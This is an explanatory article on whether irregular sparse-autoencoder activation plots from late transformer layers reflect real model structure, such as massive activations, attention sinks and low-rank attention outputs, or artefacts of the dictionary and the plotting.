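# Feature collapse and irregular activations in late transformer layers: model structure or artefact of sparse coding?

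## What do top-k activation plots show, and what is in dispute?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network while it produces an output. A language model computes long lists of numbers, hundreds or thousands for every word, that nobody can read directly. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds each list from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, and then plot the entries that activate most strongly. When the numbers come from the late part of a model, these plots can look irregular: a few values are far larger than the rest, points form tight groups, or much of the dictionary is inactive or redundant. The irregularity may come from the model, the dictionary or the plot.

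### From text to next-token scores

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 blocks and uses vectors of 768 numbers, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one point in this processing.

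Each block has two parts. The attention layer carries information from one token position to another, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one block to the next as two additions:

m = h + Attn(h)

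h_next = m + MLP(m)

The running sum h is the residual stream. After 30 blocks, it is the starting vector plus 60 additions, so a late activation contains everything that earlier blocks added and later blocks did not cancel.

Those equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector before a layer takes it as input. Because of this rescaling, one very large number in the stream makes all the others smaller in the next layer's input. After the last block, a final map called the unembedding turns the activation into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

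"Late layers" here means the last third of the blocks. The last one or two need separate treatment because their output goes almost directly into the unembedding. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took this into account in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* by training their SAEs five sixths of the way through models of the GPT-4 series and three quarters of the way through GPT-2. They wanted a layer near the end that had many features but was not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

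### Why take an activation apart

Reading an activation one number at a time works badly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features (properties of the text) than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. If few features are present on any one token, the small overlaps between their directions cause little interference.

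Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and neurons that respond to unrelated things are weak evidence for it. Bricken and colleagues found such neurons even in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out. A toy case illustrates their explanation. Suppose four equally common contexts each call for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one context only, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower average loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

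According to Barez and colleagues, dictionary methods can also return readable entries where there is no superposition. A readable entry therefore does not prove that the model uses it as a unit. We therefore use the neutral name "latent" for an entry in an SAE's dictionary and reserve "feature" for what the model itself represents.

### The SAE and its sparsity rules

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list z of latent activations, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂:

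z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is the rule that sets most of the list to zero. The numbers that go into σ are the pre-activations. Each column of D is one latent's decoder direction, so x̂ is the offset b plus a weighted sum of the directions of the latents that fired. Training adjusts all of this to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

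The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activations that are not sparse enough, and some variants omit it. Finding the best sparse combination exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the encoder approximates it quickly with a single matrix multiplication followed by σ. The dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

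Papers usually report two numbers for an SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the average of ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. Gao and colleagues report the same kind of ratio, which they call normalised MSE, but they first rescale every activation to length one. FVUs on raw and rescaled activations are not directly comparable, since a few very long vectors can dominate the raw version.

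The main variants differ in how they keep z sparse. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, set them side by side:

- An L1 SAE adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the latent activations, which pushes weak latents to zero and shrinks strong ones too.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so that k becomes an average, and after training it uses one fixed threshold instead.
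- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes whatever falls below it, and pays a training penalty for the number of latents left.

A miniature case makes the difference concrete. Take a TopK SAE with six latents and k = 2, and two tokens with invented pre-activations.

| Latent | Token 1, before | Token 1, after | Token 2, before | Token 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
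| B | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 4.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| E | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| F | −1.5 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |

On token 1 the SAE drops latent C, although C is almost as strong as B. On token 2 it keeps B at 0.2, which may be noise. Dropping C, D and E on token 1 would leave a squared error of 22.49 out of a total squared length of 70.53, or 32%, nearly all of it due to C. This assumes that the decoder directions are orthogonal and have length one, and that all the positive latents together would reconstruct the activation exactly, ignoring the offset. On the same two tokens, a BatchTopK SAE would keep the four largest values overall, three on token 1 and one on token 2.

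When Bussmann and colleagues counted active latents in a BatchTopK SAE, they found only one on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The beginning-of-text token was among those with the fewest. A TopK SAE would activate the same number for every token.

### Two meanings of "top-k"

The k in a TopK SAE changes the activations themselves, while the k in a top-k display only selects which activations the reader sees. These displays show either the strongest latents for a given token or the strongest tokens for a given latent. Bricken and colleagues built an interface for each direction. One shows example texts for every latent, and the other shows all the latents active on each token of a text. The second is not strictly a top-k display, because it leaves out no active latents.

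The two can mislead when combined. A display of the three strongest latents for token 1 above would list A, B and then a zero, and a reader could easily conclude that only two latents responded to the token. A display of the pre-activations would show C in third place at 4.7. A top-k display can also show latents from an L1 SAE, which has no TopK rule. If a plot's caption gives only "top-k", readers therefore can't tell whether the missing latents were weak, strong but cut by the SAE, or active but not drawn.

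### Extreme values, clusters and four kinds of collapse

Three irregular patterns turn up in these plots. One is a scattering of extreme values: a few latents or a few tokens with responses so large that everything else disappears into the bottom of the scale. (Raw activations have extreme values of their own, the so-called massive activations, confined to a few dimensions and a few tokens.)

Another pattern is clustering, where points gather in tight groups instead of spreading out. When Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each latent in one of their dictionaries fires, they found two clusters, one firing on about one token in 100,000 and the other on about one in 10 million. Human readers could make sense of almost all the latents in the more frequent cluster and almost none in the rarer one.

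Collapse is the hardest to pin down, because people use the word for at least four different things.

Collapse can mean that the activations themselves occupy few directions. Two common measures of this are the variance share of the first principal component (PC1) and the effective rank. PC1 is the direction along which the mean-centred activations vary most, and its share of the total variance shows how much that one direction dominates. Effective rank takes the spread along every principal direction into account. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) defines it as exp(−Σ p ln p), where each p is the spread σ along one principal direction divided by the sum of all the spreads. With four directions, the effective rank is 4 if the spreads are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. The paper reports an effective rank of around 60% of the available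 dimensions for attention layer outputs, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

That 90% appears to conflict with *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), which reports that PC1 alone holds 97% of the variance of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream about halfway through the model. Wang and colleagues studied the same model at nearly the same depth. Most of the conflict comes from a handful of tokens. Wang and colleagues excluded activations of extreme length, and Delisle and Tan report that leaving out just the first token of each text cuts PC1's share from 97% to 3%. The formulas also differ, since share of variance uses the squared spread along each direction and effective rank uses the unsquared spread. Activations that look "collapsed" by share of variance can therefore still have a fairly high effective rank. If PC1 held 97% of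 the variance and the other 4,095 directions split the rest equally, the effective rank would be about 2,750, or 67% of the maximum.

A second use of the word refers to dead latents, entries of the dictionary that never fire on a large sample of tokens, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 million. By that standard, up to 90% of their latents died without countermeasures, and 7% died in their 16-million-latent SAE with countermeasures. Barez and colleagues suggest a much looser test, under which a latent active on fewer than 0.01% of tokens may count as dead. This would include a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens, which Gao and colleagues would count as alive. Dense latents are the opposite of dead ones and fire on more than about 10% of tokens. Some density follows from the size and sparsity of the SAE, because the average firing rate equals L0 divided by the number of latents. Gao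 and colleagues trained one SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512, so its average latent had to fire on a quarter of all tokens.

Collapse can also mean that many latents share one direction, so the dictionary has fewer distinct features than its size suggests. In each of ten dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 latents that each point partly along PC1 and together reconstruct it. The shared direction can also be in the encoder instead of the decoder. A researcher who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues reported in a comment on the same page that more than half of the latents fired very rarely, and that these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction but different decoder directions. On one input, 95% of these rare latents fired at once.

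Finally, many tokens can share the same latents, so a display lists nearly the same entries for unrelated words. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations were aligned with PC1, leaving about one to represent the rest of the token's activation.

These kinds of collapse can occur together, and one may cause another. In a published set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found the most dead latents where the effective rank was lowest, which was at the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers. But finding one kind is not evidence for the rest, because half a dictionary can be dead while the activations fill their space quite evenly.

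### Model, method, or both

Each of these patterns has three possible explanations. It may exist in the raw activations, in which case it should be visible without a dictionary. It may be an artefact of the SAE's training, its sparsity rule or the choices behind the plot. Or real structure in the activations may cause the method to fail in some way, so that the plot reflects a real property of the model but misrepresents it.

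The dispute is about as old as language-model SAEs. Bricken and colleagues judged their cluster of very rare latents to be "an artifact of the autoencoder training process". This view had some support, since longer training eliminated more of these latents, which would be odd if the model depended on them. The researcher who replicated their work leaned towards the opposite view, because the latents' shared encoder direction reappeared when training started from a different random seed, which suggested "a true thing about the model".

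Recurrence of that kind rules out an accident of one training run, but not a flaw in the method, which could produce the same error each time on the same data. One result of the replication does point to the method. When the researcher forced the SAE to be orthogonal to the shared direction, a rare cluster still formed around a new direction. Perhaps the direction came from the model, and the training procedure caused many latents to cluster around it. Nobody could say what the direction represented, so the question remained unresolved.

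Delisle and Tan give the clearest example so far of real structure in the activations causing a fault in an SAE. PC1's dominance is a fact about the activations and can be measured without an SAE. But a TopK SAE can rebuild PC1 with one well-aligned latent or with dozens of partly aligned ones whose leftover parts cancel, and the TopK rule doesn't favour either, so each training run ends up with a different set of latents. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no counterpart in a second run. Adding a penalty on the size of the latent activations fixed the problem without changing the model's activations, and removing PC1 from the activations before training fixed it without changing the TopK rule. This suggests that neither the model nor the method is solely responsible.

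It is less certain how far this applies to late layers, because Delisle and Tan took most of their measurements at the middle block. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for 93–94% of the variance at blocks 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final block, where the most important latents already recur from run to run without any repair. An irregular plot from that model's final block would therefore need another explanation.

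## What do late-layer activations look like without a dictionary?

Much of the irregularity in these plots is already visible in the model's activations before an SAE is trained. Through most of the residual stream, a handful of values are thousands of times larger than the rest. Some tokens draw attention regardless of what the text is about, attention layers write to a limited part of the available space, and in some models nearly all MLP neurons are inactive on any one token. Activations also vary greatly with depth, and the fall in PC1's share at the final block of Pythia-1.4B is consistent with a change that many models show just before their output.

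### A few values thousands of times larger than the rest

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these extreme values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They loosely define an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median magnitude at that layer. (They use "activation" for a single number, not the whole vector.) They fed short sentences to Meta's Llama 2 7B and examined the output of one middle layer, which held about 40,000 numbers. The four largest had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The median magnitude was 0.2, and 99% were below about 1.1. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest magnitude was 7,100 and the median was 0.3.

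The values appear in the same places each time. In Llama 2 7B, they occupy dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token of the text and on the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B, they occupy two other dimensions and appear only on the first token. In some models, they also appear on commas and words such as "and" and "of". Their size barely depends on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest value in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

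Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022. An outlier feature is a whole dimension that takes large values on many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues searched for dimensions that exceed 6.0 on at least 6% of tokens, in at least a quarter of the layers and in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which held massive activations. So dropping the first token from an analysis may remove most of the massive values, but it leaves the outlier dimensions in place.

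Training produces the massive values. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) followed nine Pythia models through training and found none at the start, when the weights were random. By the end, the largest value was 83 times the median in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 times in the 1.4-billion model and 3,200 times in the 12-billion model. The smallest model falls well short of the definition of a massive activation, although its activations show the same spike. In the middle layers of the larger models, the ratio was still rising when training stopped. In the last one or two layers, it was much smaller and had peaked early, then declined.

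### How the values enter and leave the residual stream

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the values arise and disappear, tracing them through Llama and Qwen models. The values appear suddenly, stay almost constant through most of the network and vanish near the end.

They start in the MLP layer of one or two early blocks, the step-up blocks. In these models an MLP layer computes

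MLP(h̃) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h̃) ⊙ (W_up h̃))

Here h̃ is the normalised activation, the three W's are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For the affected tokens SiLU makes hardly any difference, so every output number is a sum of products of two linear functions of h̃. In the dimensions that spike, a single direction s dominates that sum:

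output ≈ λ(s · h̃)²

The constant λ is very large in these dimensions. Normalisation gives every h̃ the same length, so the output varies only with the angle between h̃ and s, and squaring the cosine magnifies differences between tokens. A token whose cosine with s is 0.5 gets 25 times the output of a token whose cosine is 0.1. The affected dimensions share nearly the same s, so they spike together and in fixed proportions.

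The first token points along s because it can attend only to itself. For that position, the attention layer therefore reduces to a fixed linear map, which turns almost any token towards s. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in each model's vocabulary in first position, between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed massive values. Full stops and line breaks behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

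Other researchers agree that the spike starts suddenly but describe the trigger differently. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) locate the jump at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B and find that the normalisation just before the MLP layer already amplifies the first token more than others. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the spike to one fixed dimension of the MLP layer's input, whose value determines whether the spike occurs. Their account and the one based on s would agree if s pointed mostly along that dimension.

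After the step-up, the middle blocks add values to the affected dimensions that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those already there, so the residual stream carries the existing values forward nearly unchanged. One or more late blocks, called step-down blocks, then add values of about the same size and opposite sign, which brings the totals back to the ordinary range. Sun, Canziani and colleagues number attention and MLP layers separately, and the table converts their layer numbers to block numbers.

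| Model | Blocks | Values enter at | Values cancel at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP of block 2 | MLP of block 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | MLP of block 4 | MLP of block 39, attention of block 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs of blocks 4 and 5 | MLP of block 27, attention of block 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP of block 5 | MLPs of blocks 45 to 47, attention of block 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP of block 7 | MLPs of blocks 35 and 36 |
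| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP of block 7 | attention of block 40 |

### Why "late" has to be split

The last third of Llama 2 7B is roughly blocks 22 to 32. The massive values are present in the outputs of blocks 22 to 30 but not in those of blocks 31 and 32, so a plot labelled "late layer" could show either state. How far from the end the values are cancelled also varies between models. Llama 3 8B also has 32 blocks, but the MLP layer of its last block cancels the values, so the output of block 31 still contains them. In Qwen2.5 14B the cancellation extends over four blocks.

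The picture also depends on which activation the researcher plots. To cancel extreme values in the residual stream, a step-down layer must itself output extreme values of the opposite sign. The MLP output of block 31 in Llama 2 7B should therefore look extreme, even though the residual stream after that block no longer does.

Before the step-down, the few affected tokens dominate any statistic based on squared activation size. After it, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. If a value of 2,600 were still present, the normalisation would shrink everything else that the unembedding receives for that token. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe the last part of the network as a refinement phase, in which attention becomes local and the lengths of the token activations even out. They add that text generation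 benefits from the full depth of the model, whereas tasks that use activations as general summaries of a text work best with the middle layers.

They place the start of this phase at about 85% of the depth. The cancellations in the table come later, the earliest at block 45 of 48, or 94%. The two boundaries need not coincide, since the gap between extreme and ordinary tokens can narrow before any cancellation if the ordinary tokens' vectors grow longer. But neither 85% nor the five-sixths point that Gao and colleagues chose for GPT-4-series models is a safe cut-off for excluding massive values, because both come before the cancellation in all six models in the table.

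### Attention sinks

The massive values affect the rest of the model mainly through attention. An attention head scores each token it can see by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. An attention sink is a token that gets a large weight regardless of its content. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that from block 3 on, directly after the massive values appear, most attention goes to the two tokens that have them.

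Normalisation connects the two phenomena. Take a token with values of 2,600 and 1,500 in two dimensions and 0.2 in the other 4,094. Normalisation rescales the vector to length 64, the square root of 4,096, so the two large values become 55 and 32 and each of the others becomes 0.004. On an ordinary token with 0.2 everywhere, each value would become 1. Normalisation therefore removes almost everything specific to a token with massive values, and all such tokens look nearly the same. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 among them after the step-up in Llama 2 7B. Their keys are almost constant too, so a head can learn queries that match them. This is useful because a head's attention weights must sum to 1. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues explain that the vector a head copies from the first token is close to zero, so a head that attends to that token adds almost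 nothing to the residual stream.

*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) documents that some models have additional sinks that work differently from the one on the first token. It leaves open what causes them during training and how they affect the generated text.

Results from two experiments seem to conflict on whether sinks need massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first MLP layer of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token. The length of that token's activation vector then stayed within twice that of the others, and the share of heads with a sink there fell from 85–100% to zero, which suggests that the massive values cause the sinks. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time, and could get either phenomenon without much of the other. Perplexity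 in the table is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better.

| Training set-up | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on attention, one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
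| Training loss from positions 1,024 to 4,096 only | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

With the bounded function, sinks became more common while the largest value fell by a factor of 25. When only distant positions counted towards the training loss, the largest value rose tenfold and most sinks disappeared. The results are compatible if a finished model relies on massive values for its sinks, but a model that can't form them learns during training to produce sinks without them. The kind of MLP layer matters less than you might expect from the mechanism above, since a model built from attention layers alone still developed values of up to 637, although over several layers.

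### What happens when the values are removed

In the best-known test, Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive values to zero at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. In Llama 2 7B this meant changing just four numbers. Perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%, which is no better than guessing. In Llama 2 13B perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero had no effect.

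In a second intervention, they replaced the massive values with their averages over 100 other texts. Perplexity in Llama 2 7B stayed at 5.47 and accuracy changed by 0.01 percentage points. Taken with the first intervention, this means the model depends on these values being large, but not on their exact size for a particular text. They behave like the constant offset in a linear equation. A latent that responds to them may therefore be reconstructing something essential to the model without representing anything about the text.

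Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) confirm the damage in other models in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. When they set the four largest values of a small GPT trained on Shakespeare to zero, its accuracy fell from 63% to 26%. Zeroing four random values made no difference. In Pythia 160M, zeroing the six largest values cut accuracy from 41% to 21%, while zeroing six random ones left it at 41%. They argue that massive values protect the model against small disturbances of its input by moving activations away from the points where neurons switch on or off. Without these values, the share of the small GPT's predictions that survived a deliberate disturbance fell from 59% to 2%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that has lost more than half its accuracy could be fragile for other reasons.

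Weakening the values, unlike deleting them, did not reduce performance. When Shi and colleagues masked some of the dimensions that dominate the input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The models trained from scratch also predicted text about as well without massive values as with them. Together, these results suggest that the values are necessary only in models that have come to depend on them.

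### Lengths and angles

Even apart from the outliers, late activations are longer than early ones. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured the average length of residual stream activations over 10 million tokens in several Pythia models and found that it increases across the layers. Some of this growth follows from addition alone, since a sum of 60 unrelated vectors of length 1 has length about √60, or 7.7. As the stream gets longer, normalisation shrinks each contribution more, so a late layer has to write a larger vector to have the same effect.

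Raw magnitudes from different layers are therefore not comparable. Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on all layers at once and had to divide the error at each layer by that layer's variance. Otherwise, training would have favoured the layers with the largest activations.

Outliers are also hard to detect from an average length. Suppose one token has length 3,000 and 1,000 others have length 20. The mean length is 23, close to the 20 it would be without the outlier, but the mean squared length is about 9,400 instead of 400. Squared error and variance both depend on averages of squares.

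Angles have a similar weakness. A few dimensions with extremely large values can dominate cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two activations point the same way, so tokens can seem to form a tight cluster when they have almost nothing in common. Shi and colleagues credit Timkey and van Schijndel with first noticing such dimensions in GPT-2, in 2021. Suppose two activations of 4,096 numbers both have the value 20 in one dimension, and each has 0.2 with a random sign in every other. The shared dimension adds 400 to the dot product, while the others cancel on average. Each squared length is 400 + 4,095 × 0.04, or about 564, so the cosine is around 0.71 even though the activations agree in the other 4,095 dimensions only by chance.

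Subtracting the mean activation, as Lawson and colleagues did before comparing neighbouring layers, removes a large value that is the same on every token. It does not remove massive activations, which occur on only a few tokens. If one token in 1,000 has a value of 2,600 and the rest have zero, the mean is 2.6, and subtracting it only lowers the large value to 2,597.4.

### How a single token can make a layer look collapsed

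Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues turned the arithmetic of the long token into a theorem. Stack the activations of one text into a matrix, with one row per token. Let M be the squared length of the first token, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the others point along the first token's direction. Then the largest singular value σ₁, the spread along the matrix's strongest direction, satisfies

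σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The squared singular values sum to M + R. With one token of length 3,000 and 1,000 tokens of length 20, M is 9,000,000 and R is 400,000, so a single direction accounts for at least 95.7% of the total even if α is zero.

In six models given maths word problems, entropy collapsed at the same layer where the first token became long. Entropy, which here measures how evenly the squared singular values are spread, fell below 0.5 bits, and its change from layer to layer correlated at −0.9 with the change in the first token's length. In Pythia 410M, the theorem's limit on entropy almost exactly matched the measured values in the middle layers, with αR small compared to M. The entropy was therefore low because one row was much longer than the rest, not because the other tokens had converged on one direction. In Llama 3 8B, deleting the first MLP layer's contribution to that row kept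 entropy at about 0.5 bits instead of 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B develop massive values in several stages, and the compression disappeared only after the contributions from all the stages were deleted.

### How many directions the other tokens use

Researchers have to set extreme tokens aside to see how ordinary ones fill the space, because effective rank is also sensitive to extreme tokens. Suppose the activations have spreads of 4, 2, 1 and 1 along four directions. Their shares p of the total spread are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the sum −Σ p ln p is 1.21, and its exponential, the effective rank, is 3.36 out of a possible 4. If one extreme token increases the first spread from 4 to 400, the effective rank falls to 1.07, although the other three spreads are unchanged. Wang and colleagues excluded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean.

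The gap in effective rank between attention outputs and the residual stream also holds in the late layers. At block 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank was 2,654 out of 4,096 (65%) for the attention output and 3,634 (89%) for the residual stream. The attention-output estimates were very stable in the middle of the model, where five separate samples of 10 million tokens gave ranks that differed by less than 0.1%.

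The difference also shows up in the model's predictions. At the middle layer, Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest directions of each kind of activation and measured how much of the prediction loss this recovered, compared with deleting the activation. For the attention output, 39% of the directions recovered 99% of the loss, while MLP outputs needed 95% and the residual stream 97%.

They trace the low rank largely to the output projection, the matrix W_O that combines the results of all the attention heads. If Z is the list of head results placed side by side, the attention output is ZW_O, and its variance along any direction e is the product of two factors:

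Var(ZW_O e) = Var(Zv̂) · ‖v‖², with v = W_O e and v̂ = v / ‖v‖

The variance left after W_O depends on how much the heads' results vary along v̂ and how strongly W_O passes that direction on. A direction that W_O scales down to a tenth keeps only a hundredth of its variance. W_O turned out to compress the heads' results into a smaller space. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between heads. The heads together have just enough dimensions to fill the residual stream, so whenever two of them write to the same directions, other directions stay nearly empty.

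The high rank of the residual stream is less consistent. In the middle of Qwen3-4B, the residual stream had an effective rank of 990, below the attention output's 1,122. In Qwen3-8B, it was 3,140 on a broad Chinese text collection but only 2,000 on computer code, again below the attention output. So a low rank can also come from the model family, narrow input, or the position in the network, as with the MLP outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's last two blocks. A researcher who sees a collapsed-looking plot should check the rank of the same kind of activation on the same text, rather than rely on a general figure for the model.

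### Neurons that are silent without any SAE

Sparsity also appears without a dictionary in the neurons inside the MLP layers. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted how many of these neurons give a nonzero output on each token. Their main model was T5-Base, an older Google language model with 3,072 such neurons per layer. It uses the ReLU function, which sets negative inputs to zero. With random weights, about half of the neurons were active, as expected if positive and negative inputs are equally likely. After training, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons, with a range of 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. The first few and last few layers were denser than the middle ones, so this sparsity does not increase steadily with depth.

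Every neuron in the first layer fired at least once over 409,600 tokens, so the silent neurons were not dead. The rarest fired on about 0.001% of tokens, while about 6.5% of the neurons fired on at least 10% of tokens and a few fired on about 50%. A long tail of rarely firing units with a small group of very frequent ones can therefore occur without an SAE.

Li and colleagues also found sparsity in an image model trained on randomly assigned labels, which gave it no meaningful categories to learn. In each layer, fewer than 10% of neurons were active. This is evidence against reading sparsity as a sign that neurons have divided the world into meaningful categories. Li and colleagues suspect that the training process pushes activations down. They also built transformers that keep only the k largest neurons in each MLP layer and found that these performed about as well as the originals. In such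 a model, a top-k pattern would come from the model itself, not from an SAE or a display.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to current models. Many, including Llama and Qwen, use SiLU instead of ReLU. SiLU turns most negative inputs into small nonzero numbers, so whether a neuron counts as silent depends on a chosen threshold. The measurements also concern neurons inside the MLP layers, so they don't show that the residual stream is sparse.

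### Does depth itself make tokens alike?

There is a theoretical reason to expect real collapse in deep models. Attention computes weighted averages, and repeated averaging makes tokens more alike. If two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each gives three quarters of its attention to itself and one quarter to the other, their values after one layer are 0.25 and 0.75. The difference halves at every layer, so after ten layers it is about a thousandth of its original size. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Dong and colleagues that repeated self-attention leads to such a rank collapse in simplified settings without residual connections.

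Trained language models have residual connections, which add the average to the old value instead of replacing it. In the example, the values become 0.25 and 1.75. The difference grows from 1 to 1.5, but the mean doubles from 0.5 to 1, so the tokens become more alike relative to the mean. At this rate, the relative difference after ten layers is 6% of the original, compared with 0.1% without the connection. A residual connection on its own therefore slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The example leaves out MLP layers, learned weights and normalisation, all of which can push tokens apart again. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues cite later theoretical work that finds normalisation can stop the loss of rank. Attention sinks may also help, because a head that attends to the first token mixes hardly anything into the others.

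Measurements in trained models favour this second picture. The effective rank of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream is similar at blocks 8, 16 and 24 (3,664, 3,611 and 3,634), whereas it should fall from block to block if depth made tokens alike. A layer with massive activations can still look collapsed, because one direction holds nearly all of the variance. If the tokens had converged, they would still point the same way with the first token left out, but when Delisle and Tan left it out in the same model, PC1's dominance disappeared.

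## What do ranking and plotting add?

A top-k display shows extreme values whatever the data, because it selects them. Suppose an SAE's latents carried no information, and each latent's response to each token were an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The largest of n draws would lie close to the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. The table gives this value for an SAE with 16,384 latents and a sample of 100,000 tokens. For comparison, the last column uses exponential noise with mean 1, which has a longer tail.

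| What the display ranks | Draws | Largest, normal noise | Largest, exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All latents on one token | 16,384 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| One latent over all tokens | 100,000 | 4.3 | 11.5 |
| All latents over all tokens | 1.6 billion | 6.1 | 21.2 |

The largest value also tends to be well separated from the rest. In 100,000 draws from a normal distribution, the average gap between the largest and second-largest values is about 0.2 standard deviations, while the gap between the tenth and eleventh is less than 0.03. A chart of a latent's ten strongest tokens can therefore seem to contain an outlier when there is only noise.

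Selecting the largest values from normal or exponential noise can't explain massive activations, which are at least 1,000 times the median. A value of 6.1 is about nine times the median magnitude of normal noise, and 21.2 is about 31 times the median of exponential noise. Selection could easily explain a latent that responds ten times more strongly to its top token than to a typical one.

The simplest control is a histogram of all the activations, with counts on a logarithmic scale so that rare values remain visible. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) includes one for 128,000 activations of a single latent, 99% of which were smaller than 0.00002. It also warns that a plot of only the strongest samples can contain an "illusory gap" where the weak activations would be. Two groups of strong responses may look like separate clusters only because the plot omits the points between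 them.

Delisle and Tan found that ranking latents by their effect on the model's predictions, instead of by their strength, often picks out latents that reconstruct PC1 and change with the random seed. Ranking by effect therefore doesn't avoid the selection problem.

### An illusion in BERT's last layer

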